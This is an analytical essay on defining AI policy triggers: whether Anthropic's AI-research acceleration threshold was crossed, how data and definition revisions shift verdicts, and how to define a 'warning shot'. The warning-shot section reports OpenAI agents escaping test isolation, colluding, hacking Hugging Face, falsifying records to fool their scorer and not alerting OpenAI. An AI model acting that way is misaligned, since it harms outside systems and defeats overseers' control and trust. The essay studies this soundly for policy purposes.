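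Anthropic and METR largely agreed on the measurements. Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, METR calculated 1.97 from the same material, and METR later estimated 1.9 from the index. The interval around that last estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so none of the three figures is distinguishable from two.

Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above two. METR, which also considered the redacted evidence, puts the chance near 50 percent. By the formula given earlier for weighing false alarms against misses, a developer who sees a 40 percent chance should act if a miss would do more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. The acceleration clause does not allow for this weighing, because it requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling without saying how confident the company must be.

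The estimate also depends on which models it includes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for its Haiku model put the speed-up at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at the public models could reasonably describe Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

The period of measurement matters as well. The policy defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year, but doesn't say whether the company must sustain it for a full year. Suppose that Anthropic had been moving at 1.97 times its old pace since mid-October 2025. By mid-July it would have done so for nine months, and its progress over the previous twelve months would have been

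(9 × 1.97 + 3 × 1) / 12 = 1.73 years' worth.

A July crossing is therefore plausible only if the threshold concerns the current pace of progress. If it requires a full year of faster progress, Anthropic could not have met it based on observed progress before October 2026.

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. If progress on tasks that need judgment was slower, the aggregate might not have doubled even if METR's estimate was right.

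### Which earlier pace counts

METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average, but the policy requires comparing it with the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest qualifying stretch was only 10 percent faster than the average, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7.

Identifying that stretch requires a definition of a model generation, which the policy doesn't give. During METR's baseline period, Anthropic released Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5. That makes five generations if every new number counts, but only two if only whole numbers count. With only two, the baseline period would fall short of the policy's minimum of three generations.

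Short descriptions of METR's finding are also imprecise about the baseline. The AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra compared the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it. Both descriptions match METR's result only if the earlier pace was fairly steady.

A larger ambiguity is whether the policy means Anthropic's progress or the whole field's. It refers to "the pace of AI progress" and to the fastest rate "we've observed", which could include other companies' models. METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 is well short of a doubling, and Epoch's general index also fell far short of doubling its recent trend. So Anthropic may have doubled its own pace even though the field as a whole did not.

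The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) helps to explain this by separating the companies' trends in a response to METR's findings, published in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun that year. The field's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. The field's earlier trend therefore already includes the jump from reasoning models, but Anthropic's earlier trend does not.

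METR offered two other explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would make the comparison misleading.

Anthropic's own progress seems the more sensible baseline for this threshold, because the aim is to detect whether AI is transforming research inside the company. But with that baseline, a company that adopts a competitor's technique late will appear to accelerate, even if AI had nothing to do with it.

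### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Nostalgebraist's main objection is that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them. Anthropic's change a year later looks much the same, so it may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. On this account, Anthropic's pace did double, but not because of automation.

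*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) partly agrees. Davidson thinks some of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Anthropic's view that AI did not cause the Mythos jump also fits this. METR accepts that other causes probably contributed in late 2025, but believes AI is now the main reason for the faster pace.

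The continued fast pace is not enough to show that METR is right to credit AI, because progress also stayed on its faster trend after OpenAI's change in 2024, without help from capable coding agents. METR's reasons are among the redacted evidence, so outsiders have to rely on its judgment or find another test.

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. If computation still grows threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold to reach the 81-fold gain in the policy's example. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three times the usual rate. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the usual rate.

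The next step is to ask how much labour this would take. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter about equally:

*algorithmic progress* ∝ √(*labour* × *experimental computation*).

Without extra computation, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at about 12.

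The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR warned in its May review that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up, so it can show how large AI's effect would have to be but not that the effect occurred. If a new training method made research easier, the faster progress would require less labour.

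However, the policy's attribution condition requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which is much less than proof. Even if METR's 80 percent is roughly right, AI would account for 0.8 of an increase from 1 to 2, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 rather than doubled it. That could still meet the condition. To show that the condition was not met, a critic would have to show that a large contribution from AI was implausible, and nostalgebraist's comparison does not show this. The comparison does make October 2025 a poor date for the crossing, because AI's role was weakest at the start of the trend.

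The final condition, that even greater acceleration seems likely, also appears to hold. METR found no obvious bottleneck, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible ones. Davidson argues that the recent speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI-assisted research. He still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later.

### What "expect" allows

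The acceleration clause lets Anthropic declare a crossing when it "expects" a doubling, but sets no minimum probability or deadline for it. "Expects" could mean that the company lacks full measurements but thinks they will show its pace has already doubled, or that it thinks its next models will double its pace. Anthropic's statement of 10 November uses the second meaning, because it relies partly on future models.

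On that reading, the clause counts a forecast of a crossing as a crossing. The NBER's committee never declares a recession based on a forecast, however likely the recession looks. There is a good argument for acting on forecasts of a dangerous capability, since some precautions take months to prepare. But the date of the crossing is then the date the company changed its assessment, which may be long before or after its models' capabilities changed.

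Forecasts of this kind have not been very accurate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. If they had applied the clause at the start of the year, they would probably have missed the crossing. Someone who expected a doubling within ten years could have declared the clause met immediately.

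Anthropic's early-November statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold shows the difficulty. The statement describes a possible future doubling. If Anthropic had thought that doubling likely, it would already have met the threshold under the reading it adopted a few days later, so only the word "may" separates the two statements.

If Anthropic had applied its November reading in August, it would probably have had to declare the threshold met then. It already had a private central estimate just below two, data showing faster-than-linear growth and a new internal model that did much better on its research test. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, which is a good reason to doubt that the pace had already doubled but a weaker reason to expect it to stay below double as models improved.

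The evidence for an observed doubling is weaker. Even after a full year of faster progress, METR's estimate from the index was 1.9, and using the policy's stricter baseline could lower it. A dating committee could reasonably record October 2026 as a borderline case for observed progress and August 2026 as the probable date for expected progress. It could not rule out an earlier crossing or, on a field-wide baseline, that no doubling had yet occurred.

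## What should happen when the data or the definition changes later?

Anthropic's pace of progress in 2026 was within a few percent of its threshold, and later corrections to a measurement are often larger than that. The company also reworded the threshold three times that year before its August verdict. A correction or a rewording can reverse a verdict even if the models stay the same.

### How the data rewrote the recession of 2001

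A data vintage is the version of a statistic available on a given day. American GDP in 2001 shows how much the vintage can matter. The government first estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the second quarter, then cut the figure to 0.2 percent in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Avoids Falling Into a Recession*. Some observers took the positive number as a sign that the slowdown would not deepen. The NBER later dated the start of the recession to March.

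The third-quarter figure was revised the other way, from a fall of 0.4 percent in the first estimate to a fall of 1.3 percent in the third. In June 2002 the St. Louis Fed (2002) thought it increasingly likely that this was the recession's only quarter of falling GDP. A month later, the annual revision showed GDP falling in all three quarters (Seskin and McCulla, *Annual Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, 2002). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2004) then revised the second quarter back to growth.

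| Vintage | First quarter of 2001 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Peak of GDP | Two falls in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the July 2002 revision | 1.3% | 0.3% | −1.3% | Second quarter of 2001 | No |
| After the July 2002 revision | −0.6% | −1.6% | −0.3% | Fourth quarter of 2000 | Yes |
| After the July 2004 revision | −0.5% | 1.2% | −1.4% | Second quarter of 2001 | No |

The two-quarter rule thus gave three results for the same events. If Congress had tied relief payments to it, the government would have started paying in July 2002, eight months after the recession ended, and would have learned two years later that no payment was due. As CNN Money (2002) pointed out, the 2002 figures also let people say that a recession had begun in January 2001, which supported the Bush administration's claim to have inherited it.

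Most revisions do not matter this much. From 1978 to 1991, the first estimate gave the right direction of quarterly change 88 percent of the time, according to the St. Louis Fed. But the 2004 revision changed quarterly growth by an average of 0.6 points. When growth is weak, a change of that size is enough to flip the result of a rule with a cut-off of zero, so revisions are most likely to do this in the cases that people dispute.

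### Dates that stay and dates that move

The NBER has not changed any date announced since it created its committee in 1978, so the March 2001 date stayed the same through all these revisions. It did revise some earlier dates, and it says it would change a date it concluded was wrong. The committee's dates are stable partly because it waits for the standard data revisions and uses several series, so a correction to one series is rarely enough to change a date.

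A date can also go unchanged because nobody re-examines it. *An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles Since the 1790's* (2005) re-dated American cycles from 1796 to 1914 with a single index of industrial production. It changed more than 40 percent of the NBER's peaks and troughs and removed the most doubtful cycles. The NBER's annual dates for that era had implied that the economy was in recession nearly every other year.

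Researchers who compile lists of banking crises revise more freely, as Laeven and Valencia did when they promoted three borderline cases to full crises and demoted one full crisis. They also changed the definition of "borderline", so when a country changes category, readers have to work out whether its figures or the definition changed. A revised list should give the reason for each change.

### A new set of tasks for METR's time horizon

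In January 2026, METR expanded its time-horizon test from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of them.

The new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. The scores of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. As a result, the doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That is a pace about 26 percent faster (165 / 131 = 1.26). METR describes it as 20 percent faster, which is about how much the doubling time shortened. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR did not retest the earliest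 models, so that trend still uses their old scores.

A revision of this size could trigger a threshold by itself. Suppose that a company had promised stronger safeguards once the pace since 2024 was double the pace since 2019. The ratio of the two paces is the long-run doubling time divided by the recent one:

old tasks: 195.8 / 108.9 = 1.80

new tasks: 196.5 / 88.6 = 2.22.

The company would have crossed its threshold in January 2026 because METR improved its test. The two estimates cover mostly the same models, and METR gives no confidence intervals for the trends since 2024, so neither ratio is clearly above or below the threshold.

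In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Its program had included a penalty that favoured shallow curves, in which a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

Other reasonable choices matter even more. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR has made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would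 have been steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. A model could therefore fall below a ten-hour threshold by doing better on easy tasks.

These errors look smaller on a calendar. If horizons double every *D* days, a correction moves the date of a crossing by

*D* × log₂(old estimate / new estimate).

With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 percent cut to the estimate moves the threshold date by about a month, and the gap between all tasks and private tasks moves it by a little over two months. That would be good precision for a historical record, but it may be too coarse for a trigger, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 less than three months apart.

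### Abilities found after release

A developer can also discover that an old model was more capable than its tests had shown. In October 2024, Anthropic said that some of its past evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It believed it was unlikely to have badly underestimated a model.

METR saw a smaller effect of this kind when it moved its tests to new software, which changed the prompts and tools around each model. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both models scored significantly higher with the old software, but the differences almost disappeared on the enlarged set of tasks. The other three models in the comparison showed no significant difference, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

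Anthropic tried to allow for late discoveries in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). The policy required the company to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available methods improved surprisingly fast, and to assess the model again once six months of such improvements had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements directly.

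When a capability is discovered late, the date of the crossing should depend on when the technique that revealed it became available. If developers already knew the technique when they finished the model, the record should move the crossing back to that day and list the original verdict as a miss. If the technique came later, the crossing should date from when it became available, because nobody could have used the capability before then. In both cases, the duty to add safeguards can only start when the capability is discovered.

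### Anthropic's changing definition of automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in version 2.1 of its policy in March 2025. It replaced or amended the wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | What would count as a crossing | Pace used for comparison |
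|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: AI fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: AI dramatically accelerates "effective scaling" | Average from early 2018 to early 2024, for the upper level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The pace expected without significant help from AI |
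| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but further acceleration must seem likely, not just possible | The faster of that expected pace and the fastest sustained pace observed without such help |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the level in version 3.0 of its policy. The policy's change log describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for the reasons.

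Version 2.1 was also clearer about whose progress counted. Its appendix defined the upper level by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, which suggests a measure of the whole field. Later versions refer only to "AI progress" or "aggregate capabilities", which allowed the dispute over whether Anthropic's own pace was the right one to measure.

Readers had noticed that "compress two years" could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic specified overall progress. Anthropic called the update minor on its website, but wrote in the policy's change log that it involved "some substantive changes" to reflect the original intent better. Neither description mentions that Anthropic had removed the fixed baseline of 2018–2024, although a marked-up copy showed the edit. The new baseline is probably harder to double, because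 progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, after most of the old baseline period.

In version 3.4, Anthropic addressed the possibility that AI merely offsets a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year, would now rise by only 6 without AI, and actually rise by 12. The April wording counts this as a doubling because 12 is twice 6. The July wording does not, because it requires twice the earlier pace, or 20 points. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is weak evidence of that. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

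This reason is sensible, and the company explained it openly, but the timing was unfortunate. The new wording took effect on 8 July, and the August risk report covered models in use by 15 July. An extra baseline can only make a threshold harder to meet, and the evidence was very close to meeting this one. If the speed-up of 1.97 that METR later calculated was relative to the fastest earlier pace, an expected pace only 1.5 percent lower would have been enough for a doubling under the April wording. A company that redefines a threshold a week before an assessment's cut-off date cannot easily show that the likely result did not influence the wording.

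### Changes that nobody announces

Anthropic gave its reasons in July, but developers sometimes fail to tell readers what they have changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and each developer's own account of its revisions, then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. It counted a change as material if the change altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, binding force, disclosure or consequences.

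For each material change, Zhu asked whether a person who read only the developer's account would learn about it. Eight pairs came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts identified 140 of them, gave only a vague indication of 134 and omitted 118. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30 percent.

The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account at all.

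Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent loosened the frameworks by weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. By the strict measure, 70 percent of these changes were silent, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in 28.

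Revisions often removed the numbers from thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It cut both the factor of two and the years, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy left out 27 of 86 material changes, even by the lenient measure. One of the omitted changes ended its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which in version 2.1 contained only cyber operations.

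The 64 percent figure needs some caution. It counts vague announcements as silence, and it falls to 49 percent if the unit is a section of the framework instead of a single commitment. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, no second person coded the changes independently, and Claude's developer is one of the companies studied. Two other Claude models that coded a sample often disagreed with Zhu about how clearly an account announced a change, but rarely about whether it mentioned the change. The lenient rate of 30 percent is therefore more reliable, and it is still high for documents that regulators use to hold companies to their promises.

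California already requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification to its framework, and the EU's code of practice requires a change log. Zhu argues that such accounts can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed, and proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy provides much of this information. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written accounts omitted two of them by the strict measure. When a threshold's wording changes, readers also need to know whether the new wording would have changed the last verdict.

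### What to freeze and what to revise

A trigger needs fixed inputs, so before testing a model, a developer should publish the definition, the test version, the prompts and tools, the token budget and the statistical method, and then apply them even if something better appears halfway through. A new definition or test should start with the next assessment, and the developer should report results under both the old and new versions for one round. METR published both old and new horizons for the same models, so anyone can see that the trend steepened because of the tasks.

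The historical record should stay open to revision. Each entry should include a date, the data vintage used to set it, and a reason for any change, and the old date should remain visible next to the new one. The table below shows how later changes could affect the duty and the record.

| What changes later | Duty to keep safeguards | Historical record |
|---|---|---|
| Better data reveal an earlier crossing | Starts at once | The date moves back, and the first verdict becomes a miss |
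| Better data suggest that no crossing occurred | Continues until the model passes an exit test | The crossing becomes a false alarm or a borderline case |
| A new definition would exclude the model | Continues | Lists the verdict under each definition |
| A new definition would include the model | Starts at the next assessment | Lists the verdict under each definition |

These rules make it easier to start a duty than to end one. The reason follows from the formula for weighing false alarms against misses. If unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit and a miss costs 9, the developer should start the safeguards at a probability of 10 percent. But suppose that half of their cost goes on setting them up. Once they are running, the developer can save only the other half by stopping, so it should lift them only when the probability falls below

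0.5 / (0.5 + 9) = 5.3 percent.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for a pause in development. A pause costs little to set up, and each extra month costs about as much as the last, so the probability at which it ends should be close to the probability at which it starts.

Without an exit test, repeated revisions would eventually trigger almost any threshold. If each of five independent revisions has a 10 percent chance of wrongly pushing a model over the threshold, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. An exit test also gives the developer a reason to keep improving its measurements after a crossing, because better data could release it from the duty.

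Penalties should depend on the vintage available at the time. A developer that followed its frozen rule and found no crossing should not be punished if a later revision moves the date, but it should act on the new information.

The main objection to freezing definitions is that early ones are often bad. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own. The company demoted it to a checkpoint in 2024 after concluding that such abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not need the stronger safeguards. If rewriting a threshold could never end a duty, companies might write vaguer thresholds from the start. A reasonable compromise is to let a new definition end an existing duty only if the developer publishes its reasons for the change and an outside reviewer agrees that the old definition was wrong.

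## How could a warning shot be defined before it happens?

An incident can trigger an if-then commitment, as a test result can. People usually have in mind a warning shot, an incident that is less than catastrophic but gives evidence of a larger danger and a reason to act. They tend to apply the label afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI called a break-in by its own AI agents an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five weeks later, OpenAI called the same event a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

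### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The test contained 898 problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own task, and OpenAI intended most of them to work alone and without internet access.

Agents had already found ways around both limits during training in May, when they began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server. In July, agents stuck on the test started breaking into other companies' systems. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20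 July.

Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Axios reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It also reported that many recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment, but none alerted OpenAI (*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

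The explanation changed as evidence came in. Early reports said the agents wanted the test's answers. The investigators later found that agents had already worked out how to get the answers, and that most of those attacking Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool the program that scored them. Under a definition based on motives, the description of the incident would therefore have changed between July and August.

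### How much harm is enough?

The simplest definitions count deaths and damage. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined a warning shot as an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. For a related question about two escalating disasters, they required more than 80 percent of a preselected panel to believe that the harm would not have reached the cut-off without AI developments after 2022. A terrorist's AI-designed pathogen could count, but drone attacks in Ukraine would not, because similar violence was possible without the technology.

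Other cut-offs differ enormously. The table compares this one with a bill in Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act, California's AI safety law SB 53, and the standard for catastrophe in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Source | What the cut-off marks | Deaths | Damage | Damage treated as equivalent to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident to report | 10 | $100 million | $10 million |
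| SB 53 | A catastrophe | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | A warning shot | More than 10,000 | More than $10 billion | $1 million |
| MIT | A catastrophe | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

Rosenberg and colleagues require 200 times as many deaths for a warning shot as California does for a catastrophe. A government that waited for that many deaths would be responding to one of the worst disasters in its history. Harm is easier to measure than an AI system's intentions, but a definition based only on harm would exclude the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody is known to have died.

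### Would a disaster change sceptics' minds?

Some online sources misreport Rosenberg and colleagues' study as finding that escalating AI disasters with 100,000 deaths would raise sceptics' estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.10 to only 0.25 percent. Both figures are in the study, but the second is from a different question.

The study ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, and 11 people worried about AI. Participants estimated how various events by 2030 would change their forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The initial median forecasts were 0.10 percent for the sceptics and 25 percent for the worried group.

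| Event | Time spent on forecast | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster above the cut-off | 10 minutes | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two escalating disasters | 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
| Two escalating disasters | One hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 10 minutes | 1% | 0.25% | 20% |
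| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | One hour | 1% | 1.0% | 25% |

The 0.25 percent estimate is for the single disaster. For two escalating disasters, the second causing at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, the sceptics estimated 0.32 percent after thinking for ten minutes and 1.3 percent after thinking for an hour. The last figure is a thirteenfold increase.

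Simple arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can move. A consistent forecaster's risk estimate after an event cannot exceed

*initial risk* / *chance of the event*.

For the single disaster, that is 0.10 / 3, or 3.3 percent. For the escalating disasters in the one-hour version, it is 0.10 / 0.25, or 40 percent. Arithmetic therefore does not explain why the sceptics stopped at 1.3 percent. These calculations are only approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

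The forecasts are fragile. After more thought, the worried group switched from treating the escalating disasters as a bad sign to treating them as a good one, and individual estimates in the one-hour version ranged from 6 to 90 percent. A small change in estimated risk could also still prompt a large response, as one sceptic wrote that even a 1 percent risk was high. A definition of a warning shot therefore shouldn't require sceptics to conclude that extinction is likely.

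The last two rows support counting incidents that reveal a danger without doing much damage. After an hour's thought, the sceptics responded almost as strongly to a finding about AI's abilities as to two disasters. If evaluators caught a model copying its weights to an outside server, for example, that would be important evidence even if they stopped it before it did any harm.

### Counting only events that provoke a response

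Some advocates of a halt to AI development judge a warning shot by whether it leads to effective action. They argue that it must come early enough, happen suddenly and surprise people, and that people must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development.

A pandemic could fail this test even if it killed millions. Investigators still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no trace of AI's involvement. Researchers would probably also use AI to fight the outbreak, which could make people want more AI. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to attribute, but governments might respond by buying AI for defence.

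These conditions help predict whether an incident will change policy, but they make a poor trigger for policy because they are circular in the same way as defining banking crises by government intervention. A government could prevent an incident from counting as a warning shot by ignoring it. Surprise also depends on the observer, so the people who predicted a danger most accurately would have the least reason to call the incident a warning shot.

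The Hugging Face incident meets some of these conditions. OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed AI's role, and the scale of the attack surprised an investigator who studies AI risk. The political reaction was mixed. Members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. But Hugging Face's chief executive called for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

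### Warning levels for loss of control

Another approach is to grade incidents, as the Romers did with financial distress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to monitor threats. The warning level depends on evidence of seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

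| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
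| 5 | Controls fail fundamentally, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The institute finds that all seven indicators have already appeared in both research and real use, which would put the world at Level 2 or higher. The scale can therefore show a growing problem before anyone dies. It is less reliable for classifying a single incident, because one incident can meet criteria for different levels.

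The Hugging Face incident could fit three of the levels. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but that classification leaves out the damage to another company's live systems. Level 4 is closer to what happened. The agents acquired credentials without permission, falsified records of some of their commands and pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. Those are three indicators, and the incident also involved concealment and measurable harm. But it was not part of a widespread pattern in real use, and the institute doesn't specify whether Level 4 requires all its conditions or only one.

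One of the scale's creators said in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. Hugging Face removed the agents and rebuilt the affected systems, which points to Level 3. Grading the evidence, the harm and the chance of reversal separately would avoid reducing these facts to one number.

### What the law counts as an incident

Laws on AI incidents have to be more exact, because developers must know when to file a report. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

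- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

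The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer that has signed the code's safety chapter has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report an incident long after it began.

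Under SB 53, the Hugging Face incident could qualify only through the clause on deception. The agents falsified some records to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could argue about whether that scorer counts as monitoring and whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code fits the incident more easily because it covers cyberattacks without requiring an injury.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports when a model hides its actions from monitoring or escapes control, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exception could exclude the incident that the bill's sponsors cite. The drafters wrote the bill before the incident was publicly disclosed, so they may not have considered a test that damaged another company's systems. A 2025 bill described by the Institute for Security and Technology has a much broader definition. It counts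 any AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction as a loss-of-control scenario, which, read literally, includes a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

### An illustrative definition

The definition below is an illustration with invented cut-offs. It has the same structure as Laeven and Valencia's rule for banking crises but replaces government measures with facts about the incident.

An incident counts as a warning shot if there is evidence of danger and at least three of the six signs are present. The evidence must show that an AI system broke into a computer system or did comparable harm without authorisation, or that a person did so with essential help from AI. Logs or an independent investigation must confirm AI's role. The signs are:

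1. The AI got past a control meant to contain it.
2. It affected people or systems outside the developer.
3. It hid or falsified a record of its actions.
4. It continued for more than 24 hours before anyone stopped it.
5. Separate AI agents cooperated without permission.
6. A similar incident occurred at another developer within 12 months.

An incident that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage would count as a warning shot even without any of the signs, if investigators confirm AI's role. A public register would list borderline cases, which have either evidence of danger and two signs, or at least half the required deaths or damage. Each entry would give separate dates for the incident, the verdict and the response.

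The table applies the definition to the Hugging Face incident and to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with the reactor in place of the AI system.

| Condition | Hugging Face | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Yes | Yes, part of the core melted |
| Got past a control | Yes, reached the internet | Yes, radioactive material escaped |
| Affected outsiders | Yes | Yes, through small releases of gas |
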